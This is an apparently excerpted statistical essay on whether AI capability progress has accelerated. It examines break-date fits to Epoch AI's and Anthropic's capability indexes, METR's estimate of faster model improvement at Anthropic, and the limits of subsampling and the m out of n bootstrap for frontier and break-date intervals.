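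Even 4% may be too optimistic, since the errors are neither independent nor equal in size. The test also compares the kinked line only with a straight line, so a rejection does not show that progress changed abruptly. Epoch AI notes that it did not compare its kinked line with smooth exponential growth. A parabola, a simple smooth alternative, fitted to the same 17 points has an AIC of 46.1 and a BIC of 48.6, about halfway between the scores of the two models that Epoch AI compared. The AIC gap corresponds to an evidence ratio of 3.5 for the kink over the parabola, against 13.5 for the kink over the straight line, and neither ratio accounts for the search for the kink's date. The data favour acceleration of some kind, but they give little evidence on whether it began on a particular date.

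The kinked line also beat the straight line in most of Epoch AI's resamples, but this is weaker evidence for a break than it seems. The resamples come from data in which the kinked line already fits better by 9.2, so they mostly repeat that advantage with some noise added. In a rough calculation on a square-root scale, the improvement is 3.0, and the kink needs 2.0 to win on AIC and 2.4 to win on BIC. If resampling adds noise with a standard deviation of one, the kink should win 85% of the time on AIC and 74% on BIC, close to the 90% and roughly 80% that Epoch AI found. A straight trend that happened to produce the same improvement by luck would give much the same percentages. Finding out how often that happens requires simulating data without a break.

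### Accelerations planted in synthetic data

Ho and colleagues ran such a simulation for the method behind the ECI. They generated artificial models whose capabilities rose steadily until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast. The benchmarks got harder at a constant rate, and each model was scored on a random quarter of them. The researchers then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one break to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

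With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also reported accelerations in artificial data that had none, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. A method with this many false alarms will tend to report real accelerations quickly, partly by luck, which may be why the size of the acceleration hardly mattered.

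The false alarm rate limits how much evidence an alarm provides. At a rate of 38%, an alarm would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the method never missed a real one. That would raise a probability of 50% to about 72%. The odds would rise about sevenfold at the lowest false alarm rate, 14%, and would less than double at the highest, 54%.

On the real data, the method placed the break in April 2024 with a speed-up factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. When they included data from before 2023, the factor fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. They call their detection method fairly ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that other evidence should then confirm. Tests on the artificial data may overstate how well the method works, because the example they describe has 600 models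 over about ten years, or about 60 a year, while Epoch AI's break analysis has about 37 a year.

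## How much does the estimated speed-up depend on where the break is placed?

Once an analyst accepts that progress has sped up, the size of the speed-up still depends on when it began. Suppose a capability index used to rise by b points a year, and the newest model scores E points above that old trend. If the faster pace began L years before that model, it produced the whole excess in L years, so

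speed-up factor = 1 + E/(b × L)

Let b be 15 points a year and E be 15 points. The estimated speed-up is a factor of 2 if the break came a year ago, 3 if it came six months ago and 5 if it came three months ago, although the scores are the same in all three cases.

Placing the break later also makes the slope after it noisier. If companies release models at a steady rate, halving the length of the last segment leaves half as many points, spread over half the time. The slope's standard error is proportional to 1/L^(3/2), where L is the segment's length, so it becomes about 2.8 times as large.

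Analysts usually choose the break date that fits best, so luck also affects the estimate through the choice of date. A few lucky scores near the end of the series pull the best-fitting break towards them and make the last segment too steep. An interval that treats the chosen date as known is too narrow, because fresh data would have led the analyst to a different date. A bootstrap can allow for this by repeating the search for the date on every resample, as Epoch AI did for the April 2024 break in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

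### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calls the speed-up factor the slope ratio. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the general public, gives several values for it. Anthropic scored its models on its own version of the ECI, now called the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's scale. It split the trend at an earlier model and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the card, lists three choices for the split:

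| Model at the break | Days before Mythos Preview | Anthropic's slope ratio | 1 + E/(b × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | about 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 1.86 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 4.28 | 3.6 |

The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is placed at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is placed at Opus 4.6, 73 days later.

The inputs for the last column come from the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, which Anthropic published nine days later. In that card, the old trend rises by 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. Dividing the same excess by different lengths of time gives results close enough to Anthropic's ratios to explain most of the gap between 1.86 and 4.28.

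The ratio of 4.28 depends on two frontier models released 61 days apart. One point of error in the difference between their scores changes the later slope by six points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 30 days later, the ratio would have been 2.9. Its score was also unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic made a scaling mistake in the Mythos Preview card by assigning 130 points to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of to the original June version, and corrected it in the Opus 4.7 card. That probably explains part of the difference between the old slopes in the two cards, 15.7 and 13.6. The speed-up ratios are unaffected, because stretching the scale multiplies the old and new slopes by the same number.

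Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend. Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio because it never reached the frontier, as Mythos Preview had already scored higher. If Opus 4.7 had been the newest frontier model, the formula would give a factor of 1.4 with the break at Opus 4.6 and 1.2 with the break at Opus 4.5. These factors probably understate Anthropic's progress, since Mythos Preview belongs to a larger and more expensive class of models than the Opus series. Still, the estimated pace of progress differs considerably depending on which of the two models, announced nine days apart, is used.

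### The same exercise on public scores

Epoch AI's public data don't include Mythos Preview, but they contain enough other Claude models to repeat the exercise. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 12 models set a new record for Anthropic. The table shows the slopes of separate straight lines fitted before and after each possible break, with the model at the break included in both.

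| Model at the break | Release date | Models in the last segment | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 6 | 13.2 | 18.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 3 | 14.0 | 36.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 2 | 14.1 | 144 | 10.3 |

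The slope before the break hardly changes, so nearly all the variation in the estimated speed-up comes from the short last segment. The final row is implausible because Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored 4.75 points more, which works out to 144 points a year.

A frontier series always ends on a record, so a line through its points ignores the time since that record. No Claude model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September. From Opus 4.8 to that date, Anthropic's best score rose by an average of 18 points a year.

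### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's estimate is less sensitive to where the break is placed because its last segment covers a full year. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and reviewed internal data. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

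When METR analysed the data in other ways, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The 95% interval leaves out the lower part of that range, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. METR's more cautious overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

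Commentators disagree about the earlier period that METR used for comparison. Bot Mutiny, Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) and the Chinese outlet 新智元 (*Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速*, 2026) say it ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) says it was the previous twelve months. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment, so the 19-month period is more likely to be right.

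On the public scores, that disagreement matters little. Starting the comparison in October 2024 lowers the earlier slope from 13.2 to 12.4 points a year and raises the speed-up factor since Sonnet 4.5 from 1.4 to 1.5. A slightly later start matters much more, because Anthropic's frontier rose by only 8.2 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September. Measured against that pace, the factor is 2.3. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason the true acceleration could be smaller than its estimate.

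The estimated speed-up also depends on the date of the break. A factor of 1.9 over one year puts Anthropic's models 0.9 years ahead of the old trend. The same lead implies a factor of 1.7 if the faster pace began in July 2025, 2.2 if it began in January 2026, and 2.8 if it began with Mythos Preview in April 2026. These factors would lead to very different forecasts for the following year.

### A jump, a new slope, or both

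Based only on a graph of released models, Mythos Preview could be a one-off jump. Anthropic might have trained a much larger model than usual, in which case later models would improve at the old rate from a higher level.

The unreleased models make a step change at Mythos hard to defend. Mowshowitz argues that the public models could reasonably be read that way, but that the internal ones rule it out. According to 新智元, METR's appendix lists four unreleased models: one from 2022 and three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The newest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up factor from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

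A rough calculation supports this. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives an old trend of about 15, so after a year the faster trend is about 14 points above the old one. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above trend, and a single jump of that size accounts for less than half of that lead.

dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, that METR rejected a jump without a change in slope. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which weakens the most natural explanation for a jump. But dprkay suspects that METR's statement about compute concerns only the change in slope, in which case a larger model could still have produced some of the rise.

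dprkay prefers a combination: a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, the factor is 1.69. The same author suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached two. These are quick refits that dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 make from METR's chart, so the second decimal place means little. But they show that a jump can absorb part of an apparent change in slope without removing it.

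The estimate also changes when the series is restricted to a single class of model. dprkay's line through the recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos models. The two lines cannot both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay thinks Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now train it on the output of Mythos models. If so, a line fitted to Opus alone would make a temporary catch-up look like a lasting change of pace.

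Two of the four unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add little independent information. None of the four comes from the period METR used for comparison. If a company's internal models are usually ahead of its released ones, adding them only at the recent end makes the later slope somewhat too steep.

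### One company or the whole industry

An industry's frontier can speed up even when no company changes its pace. Suppose company A is at 130 points and gains 5 a year, while company B is at 120 and gains 15. After a year B overtakes A, and the frontier's growth rises from 5 points a year to 15.

Combining companies into one frontier can also hide a break. If company B is 10 points behind a rival, both gain 15 points a year, and B then speeds up to 20, the combined frontier will keep rising at 15 points a year until B catches up two years later.

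In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of posts on LessWrong, nostalgebraist responds to METR's assessment by arguing that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models dominated the frontier at the time. On this account, Anthropic's pace stayed much the same until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice.

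The public scores support the first half of this account. OpenAI's best score rose by less than three points between March 2023 and August 2024. Its reasoning model o1-mini then raised that score by 7.6 points at once, and it rose by 15.6 points a year from there to April 2026. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that set records in that period and the two months after it. The growth of Anthropic's best score changed much less, from 11.1 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 13.3 points a year from then until September 2025.

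nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving later than at OpenAI. This would make it a one-time gain from a known technique. It would not be a sign that AI was speeding up its own development.

The timing counts against this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than the company's previous best. That jump was almost the same size as OpenAI's with o1-mini, and it came eight months before METR's break. But Anthropic may have scaled up this kind of training only later, so the explanation remains possible. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

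When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. Lorica (2026) also highlights this result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is catching up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the other companies' scores distort the comparison. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace.

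Another objection is that AI may not have caused the speed-up. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. OpenAI's own figures show its researchers using about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This is reasonable evidence that heavier use of AI does not directly speed up research. It doesn't contradict the rise in Anthropic's scores, which could be real whatever caused it.

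### Eight curves compared by their forecasts

A break is only one way to describe an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. This is a harder test than goodness of fit, because a more flexible curve can easily fit better but forecast worse.

The simplest candidate was a straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. A third was either a straight line or a line with one break, whichever scored better on BIC. The other five were curves that steepened continuously, ranging from a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

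Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest part of the data, measured its errors on later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process to the end of the series. The main criterion was the typical error over the next six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, including one that interpolates the frontier day by day so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

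They applied this to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the first three. Reasoning models showed an immediate jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

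This factor differs from a speed-up over time. On the ECI, the slopes of 14 and 6 points a year give a ratio of 2.3, but the two lines cover some of the same months. Epoch AI's factor of 1.85 compares the whole frontier before and after April 2024. A reader who sees only "about twice as fast" cannot tell which comparison it refers to.

Sorting models by type removes one source of false precision, the search for a break date. But the analysts chose the types already knowing which distinction had turned out to matter. Their ECI test begins with data up to June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models appeared, so no forecaster could then have fitted a separate trend line for them. Epoch AI also notes that companies increased reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the computing power they used to run models at around the same time, so the label "reasoning" covers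 several changes.

To test how stable the ranking of curves was, Epoch AI dropped individual observations or short blocks of data and checked whether a different curve came first. Several steepening curves remained competitive on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

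### Curves that level off

Forecasts differ most when one of the candidate shapes flattens. Early in 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed. They offered the fit mainly to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. An S-curve looks much like exponential growth until it nears its steepest point, so early data give little information about where that point lies.

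Later results went against the flattening. The frontier horizon rose by about seven hours between November 2025 and February 2026, after rising by about two and a half hours in the preceding three and a half months, whereas gains should have shrunk past the steepest point. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in the year, had put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. Kinniment and colleagues still found tenfold growth in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

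Jonas Moss's LessWrong reanalysis found that several rival trajectories fit METR's data, so the failure of one S-curve does not settle the long-run shape. dprkay suspects that capability indexes tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. If that is right, a real acceleration could look like a straight line on the ECI or AECI. METR raises a separate concern about Anthropic's benchmarks, which are increasingly saturated.

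## Do subsampling and the m out of n bootstrap repair the intervals?

The naive bootstrap fails for a maximum because a resample of n observations contains the largest one about 63% of the time. Subsampling and the m out of n bootstrap make this less frequent by drawing only m observations, with m much smaller than n, and then rescaling the results to the size of the full dataset. With enough data, they give valid intervals for a maximum and for the date of a jump. But frontier data are scarce and each model has a fixed place in time, so neither method helps much with the break dates and slopes in AI trends.

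### The two algorithms

Let r(n) be the factor by which the error of an estimate shrinks with n observations: √n for an average and n for the maximum of uniform draws. Both methods then follow the same steps:

1. Compute the estimate T from all n observations.
2. Draw m observations at random. Subsampling draws them without replacement, so none appears twice. The m out of n bootstrap puts each one back before drawing the next.
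3. Compute the estimate again from the m observations and call it T*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, recording r(m) × (T* − T) each time.
5. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the recorded values, q(2.5%) and q(97.5%). The 95% interval runs from T − q(97.5%)/r(n) to T − q(2.5%)/r(n).

An estimate from m observations has a larger error than one from n, so the last step multiplies the observed errors by r(m)/r(n). With 1,000 observations and m = 100, this divides the errors by 3.2 for an average and by 10 for a uniform maximum. The interval is reflected, so it can extend above the observed maximum.

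Both methods need m to grow without limit as n grows, so that the distribution of the error from m observations approaches its large-sample shape. They also need m/n to shrink to zero, so that T is much closer than T* to the true value and can stand in for it. Setting m to n^(2/3) meets both conditions. It gives an m of 100 for 1,000 observations (10% of the data) and 10,000 for a million (1%).

Horowitz explains that subsampling works so widely because a subsample drawn without repeats is itself a random sample of size m from the population, so its errors have exactly the right distribution for that size. A full-sized bootstrap resample is drawn from the sample, which only resembles the population.

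In 1986, Jan Swanepoel gave conditions under which the m out of n bootstrap is consistent for the maximum of a sample. Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, showed that subsampling requires little more than that the rescaled error converges to a limiting distribution. Bickel and colleagues extended much of this to draws with replacement, under the extra condition that, roughly, about √m repeated observations do not change the estimate much. Bickel and colleagues also noted that the m out of n bootstrap had worked in every known realistic example of bootstrap failure.

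### Why smaller draws work for a maximum

The chance that m draws with replacement include the observed maximum M is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m. This is roughly m/n when m is small compared with n, so the bootstrap distribution's spike at zero error disappears as m/n approaches zero.

Suppose the passenger from the bus example has recorded 1,000 waits. A resample of m = 100 waits contains the longest one only 9.5% of the time. Otherwise, its maximum is one of the next few dozen longest waits, and the distribution of the resampled errors is close to the exponential distribution of the real error.

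The memoryless argument that gave the reflected interval a coverage of 7/8 also works here. The interval now starts at M and extends upwards by m/n times the distance from M down to the 2.5% point. If k gaps between neighbouring observations make up that distance, the interval covers the true limit with probability

1 − (1 + m/n)^(−k).

Setting m = n and k = 3 gives 7/8 again. For 1,000 uniform observations and a nominal level of 95%, the results are:

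| Observations drawn (m) | Chance of redrawing the maximum | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 87.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 94.1% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 93.4% |

Coverage can exceed 95% because the true limit is always above M, so an interval that starts at M can only miss by ending below the limit. When m is 10, the chance of redrawing the maximum is below 2.5%, so the lower end rises above M and the interval can also miss by starting above the limit. Ten observations are also too few for the error's distribution to have its large-sample shape.

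In simulations by Bickel and colleagues, the m out of n bootstrap improved coverage, but only slowly as the sample grew. They computed nominal 90% confidence bounds for the lower limit of a distribution. The naive bootstrap covered the limit 75% of the time with 50, 100 or 400 observations. Drawing only 16 observations per resample raised coverage to 82% with a sample of 50 and 87% with a sample of 100. Combining results from two values of m to extrapolate to the full sample size helps when the ordinary bootstrap works, but it made coverage worse here.

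### Coverage for the date of a jump

Seijo and Sen proved that the m out of n bootstrap is also consistent for the date of a jump, where the usual bootstraps fail. They tested it on four kinds of artificial data with three choices of m. The table gives the range of coverage across the four kinds for nominal 95% intervals:

| Method | 50 observations | 200 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
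| Naive bootstrap | 80–83% | 79–80% | 81% |
| m = n^(14/15) | 83–85% | 84–85% | 85–87% |
| m = n^(9/10) | 85% | 84–87% | 87–88% |
| m = n^(4/5) | 87–88% | 88–91% | 90–91% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 93–96% | 94–95% | 95–96% |

With 500 observations, the best of the three choices of m was 145, and its intervals still missed the true date 9 to 10% of the time, about twice as often as they should. The smoothed bootstrap, which draws new dates from an estimated curve, had coverage close to 95% even with 50 observations, and its intervals were generally no wider. Seijo and Sen suggest that the m out of n bootstrap may have done worse because nobody knows the best way to choose m.

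### The rate has to be known

The rescaling step requires the rate r(n), which for a break date can be n, √n or n^(1/3), depending on the kind of break and the fitted line. If an analyst draws 28 observations from 149, rescaling shrinks the resampled errors to 19%, 43% or 57% of their size, respectively. The same resampled dates could therefore produce intervals that differ in width by a factor of three.

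Even for a plain maximum, the convergence rate depends on the distribution. The error shrinks like 1/n if observations are as common near the upper limit as elsewhere, but only like 1/√n if their density falls linearly to zero there. Very few AI models come close to the best one, so the slower rate may fit the ECI better. Using it would make the interval for the upper limit more than twice as wide.

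Analysts can try to estimate the rate from the data. They draw subsamples of several sizes m, compute the variance of the estimate at each size and plot log variance against log m. If r(n) = n^β, the points should lie near a line with slope −2β.

Dalitz and Lögler tested estimates of the rate β in moonboot, their software package for the m out of n bootstrap, and found that they depend heavily on which subsample sizes the analyst tries. For the maximum of 100 uniform draws, the true β is 1. Subsamples of about 3 to 10 observations gave an average estimate of 0.68, while subsamples of about 6 to 40 gave 0.96. For an ordinary average, where the true β is 0.5, the smaller sizes did better, giving 0.47 compared with 0.60 for the larger ones. Dalitz and Lögler recommend working out the rate from theory or by simulating a model of the data.

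### The choice of m

The two conditions describe what happens as n grows, so they don't determine which m to use for a particular dataset. Dalitz and Lögler note that n^(2/3) is the optimal order for quantiles such as the median, but Bickel and colleagues give n^(1/3) as the best order for the end of a distribution. For 149 observations, n^(2/3) means drawing about 28 and n^(1/3) about five.

Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap*, studied a rule that lets the data decide:

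1. List candidate sizes, each 75% of the one before. For 149 observations, these are 149, 112, 84, 63, 48, 36, 27, 20 and so on.
2. Run the bootstrap at each size and record the rescaled errors.
3. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, plot the cumulative distributions of the errors and measure the largest vertical distance between them.
4. Choose the size at which this distance is smallest.

If m is too large, the errors still include a spike whose height changes with m. If m is too small, the error distribution has not yet converged. Between these extremes, nearby values of m should give nearly the same distribution.

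Dalitz and Lögler compared Bickel and Sakov's rule with two others on the maximum of uniform draws, an ordinary average, a rank correlation and an unusual measure of the centre of a distribution, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. Coverage under Bickel and Sakov's rule approached 95% as the data grew, and was slightly better than under its closest rival for three of the four estimates. Another rule, which picks the m at which the interval's ends are most stable, always chose a fixed share of the data, which violates the second condition. Its coverage stayed too low for all four estimates, and was about 70% for one even in large samples.

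Bickel and Sakov's rule gave values of m that varied considerably from one simulated dataset to the next, so two analysts with equally good data could use quite different values and report different intervals.

### The price when the ordinary bootstrap works

When the ordinary bootstrap works well, drawing samples smaller than the original dataset wastes information. Horowitz reports that the ordinary bootstrap's error in estimating a distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n in most applications, while subsampling's error shrinks more slowly, like 1/n^(1/3).

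In Dalitz and Lögler's simulations, subsampling matched the ordinary bootstrap for an average only with more than about 2,000 observations and a lucky choice of m. Subsampling without replacement also tends to make intervals too narrow, because a subsample that contains much of the data cannot differ much from the full sample. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily show up as wider intervals.

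For an average, drawing without replacement multiplies the variance by 1 − (m − 1)/(n − 1), which makes it too small. Drawing 28 of 149 observations makes the interval 10% too narrow and lowers its coverage from 95% to about 92%. Drawing seven of 17 makes it 21% too narrow and lowers coverage to about 88%, before accounting for the usual small-sample problems. The analyst can correct this for an average, or avoid it by drawing with replacement.

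### Near ties and small breaks

The guarantees above are pointwise, meaning they hold for any fixed truth, such as a leader that is two points ahead. As with the ordinary bootstrap near a tie, there may be no single sample size large enough for every possible truth. Uniform validity means that such a sample size exists.

The difference matters when two models are close. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and model A's true score is two standard errors above model B's. B is unlikely to score higher by luck, and the winner's curse is only 0.05 standard errors. A subsample of 34 tasks has a standard error 2.4 times as large, so the same lead is only 0.8 standard errors. The winner's curse is then 0.25 of these larger standard errors. Relative to sampling error, the models are therefore much closer in the subsamples than in the full test.

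Adding more tasks does not fix this problem, because for any number of tasks there is a smaller gap between models that causes it again. In the worst case, the leader is many standard errors ahead on the full test but only a tiny fraction of one ahead on a subsample. The method then corrects the leader's score as if the models were nearly tied on the full test. A nominal 95% interval for the top score covers the true value about 83% of the time with two models and only 31% of the time with ten. Nearly all the misses are intervals that fall below the true value.

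Romano and Shaikh proved that subsampling is uniformly valid if the distribution of the rescaled error is nearly the same for m observations as for n, whatever distribution the data come from. They also proved that if this condition fails, intervals at some confidence level will not have their stated coverage. Donald Andrews and Patrik Guggenberger independently showed that subsampling can fail in this way, and described methods for overcoming the problem in a separate 2009 paper.

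Small changes in slope cause similar trouble. Epoch AI's kinked line improved on a straight one by 9.2 on the AIC scale, against a penalty of 4. That improvement grows roughly in proportion to the number of points, so with seven of the 17 points it would be about 3.8, less than the penalty. A break that is fairly clear in the full data would be doubtful in a typical subsample, and rescaling could not correct the resulting scatter in the estimated break dates.

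### Applying the methods to the AI frontier

With m = n^(2/3), the two possible readings of Epoch AI's data give these figures:

| | 149 models | 17 frontier points |
|---|---|---|
| Observations drawn (m) | 28 | 7 |
| Chance of redrawing the leader, with replacement | 17% | 35% |
| Chance of redrawing the leader, without replacement | 19% | 41% |
| Average number of different observations, with replacement | 25.6 | 5.9 |

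If the aim is to estimate an upper limit for model capability, a resample size of 28 from 149 models is reasonable. For independent uniform data, the m out of n bootstrap interval would cover the true limit about 95.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the naive reflected interval. But AI models are neither independent nor uniform, so the real coverage could be well below 95.5%.

Seven draws are far too few to estimate a break date. A kinked line has four parameters: a starting level, two slopes and a date. In about 5% of resamples with replacement, the seven draws contain four or fewer different points. The early slope is even harder to estimate, because only six of the 17 frontier points fall before April 2024. In 29% of resamples with replacement, and 16% without, at most one of those six points is included, which is not enough to estimate a slope. The n^(1/3) rule would give only three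 points for four parameters.

If Epoch AI resampled the 17 frontier points directly, a smaller m would have no spike to remove and would only add noise.

Each draw from the 149 models takes a new maximum, but the draws distort the trend. The best model in a subsample of 28 is, on average, about the fifth best of the 149. A resample of 28 omits GPT-4 83% of the time. GPT-4 led by 3.95 points at the start of 2024, so the resampled frontier at that date is at least 3.3 points too low on average, compared with 1.8 points for the naive bootstrap.

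Drawing fewer models distorts the early frontier most because few models existed then. Only five had come out by the time GPT-3.5 was released in March 2022, and 35% of subsamples without replacement contain none of them, so the trend in those subsamples starts later and at a different level. Rescaling multiplies every error by the same number, which would be right only if the frontier were too low by a similar fraction at every date.

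### Blocks of consecutive models

For data in time order, statisticians usually subsample blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves their order and the dependence between neighbours. Romano and Wolf, for example, recomputed a regression estimate on smaller blocks of the observed sequence. *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling* (Politis, Romano and Wolf, 2001) shows that the approach works under very weak conditions, including for some series whose behaviour changes over time.

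Blocks work well when the slope is constant, since each block contains a short piece of the same trend, but poorly when there is a single break, which most blocks miss. The 17 frontier points contain 11 blocks of seven consecutive points. Five lie entirely after the April 2024 break, and only four have at least two points on each side of it. The 149 models contain 122 blocks of 28, and at most 27 of these can include models from both sides.

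A search for a kink in a block that doesn't contain the break would still return a date, but that date would reflect noise or a smaller change in the trend. Longer blocks would contain the break more often, but they overlap so much that they are nearly identical, and m/n would no longer be small.

### A use on METR's data

The m out of n bootstrap is better suited to the curves that turn METR's test results into time horizons, because each curve is fitted to results from many tasks. Gabor Gulyas used it for this in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, which covers 18 frontier models released between March 2023 and December 2025.

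METR's logistic curve assumes that success falls off in the same way on either side of the 50% point. Gulyas replaced it with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never rises as tasks get longer and produces a series of flat steps. The isotonic fit predicted held-out results somewhat better, with a mean squared error of 0.1115 versus 0.1212 for the logistic curve.

The ordinary bootstrap is again inconsistent for a step curve, because the curve's error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3) rather than 1/√n. Gulyas therefore resampled with m = n^(2/3). The steps also mean that a small change in the data can move the point where the curve crosses 50% by a whole step. To smooth this out, Gulyas read each horizon off the median of the resampled curves, so the choice of m can affect the horizons as well as their uncertainty.

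| Measure | Doubling time with logistic curve | Doubling time with isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 121 days | 130 days |
| 80% time horizon | 121 days | 111 days |
| Average over the whole curve | 128 days | 130 days |

The doubling time moved by 2 to 8%, in opposite directions for the 50% and 80% horizons. These changes are small compared with METR's interval of 107 to 161 days. They also combine the effects of a new curve, a new way of reading off the horizon and a new bootstrap, so the table does not show how much the smaller resamples contributed.

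Gulyas's comparison resamples test results, so the list of frontier models stays fixed. It does not test how wide the interval around the doubling time should be. A smaller m fixes the bootstrap for each model's curve, but the uncertainty from having only 18 models on the trend line remains.

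## Which other methods give valid intervals for a frontier or a break date?

The m out of n bootstrap leaves out most of the data in every draw, which is a problem for a trend fitted to only 17 frontier points. Several other methods use all the points. Some test each possible break date against the data and keep the dates that the test doesn't reject. Others simulate new data from a fitted model or assign a probability to every date. These methods can give valid intervals where the naive bootstrap fails, but statisticians designed most of them for hundreds of observations.

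### Keeping every date that a test does not reject

An analyst can build a 90% confidence set for a break date by test inversion. For each candidate date, the analyst tests the hypothesis that the break happened then, and keeps the date if the test doesn't reject it at the 10% level. A valid test rejects the true date 10% of the time, so the set contains the true date 90% of the time.

Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, use a test that compares how well different dates fit. Applied to Epoch AI's kinked line, the procedure has three steps:

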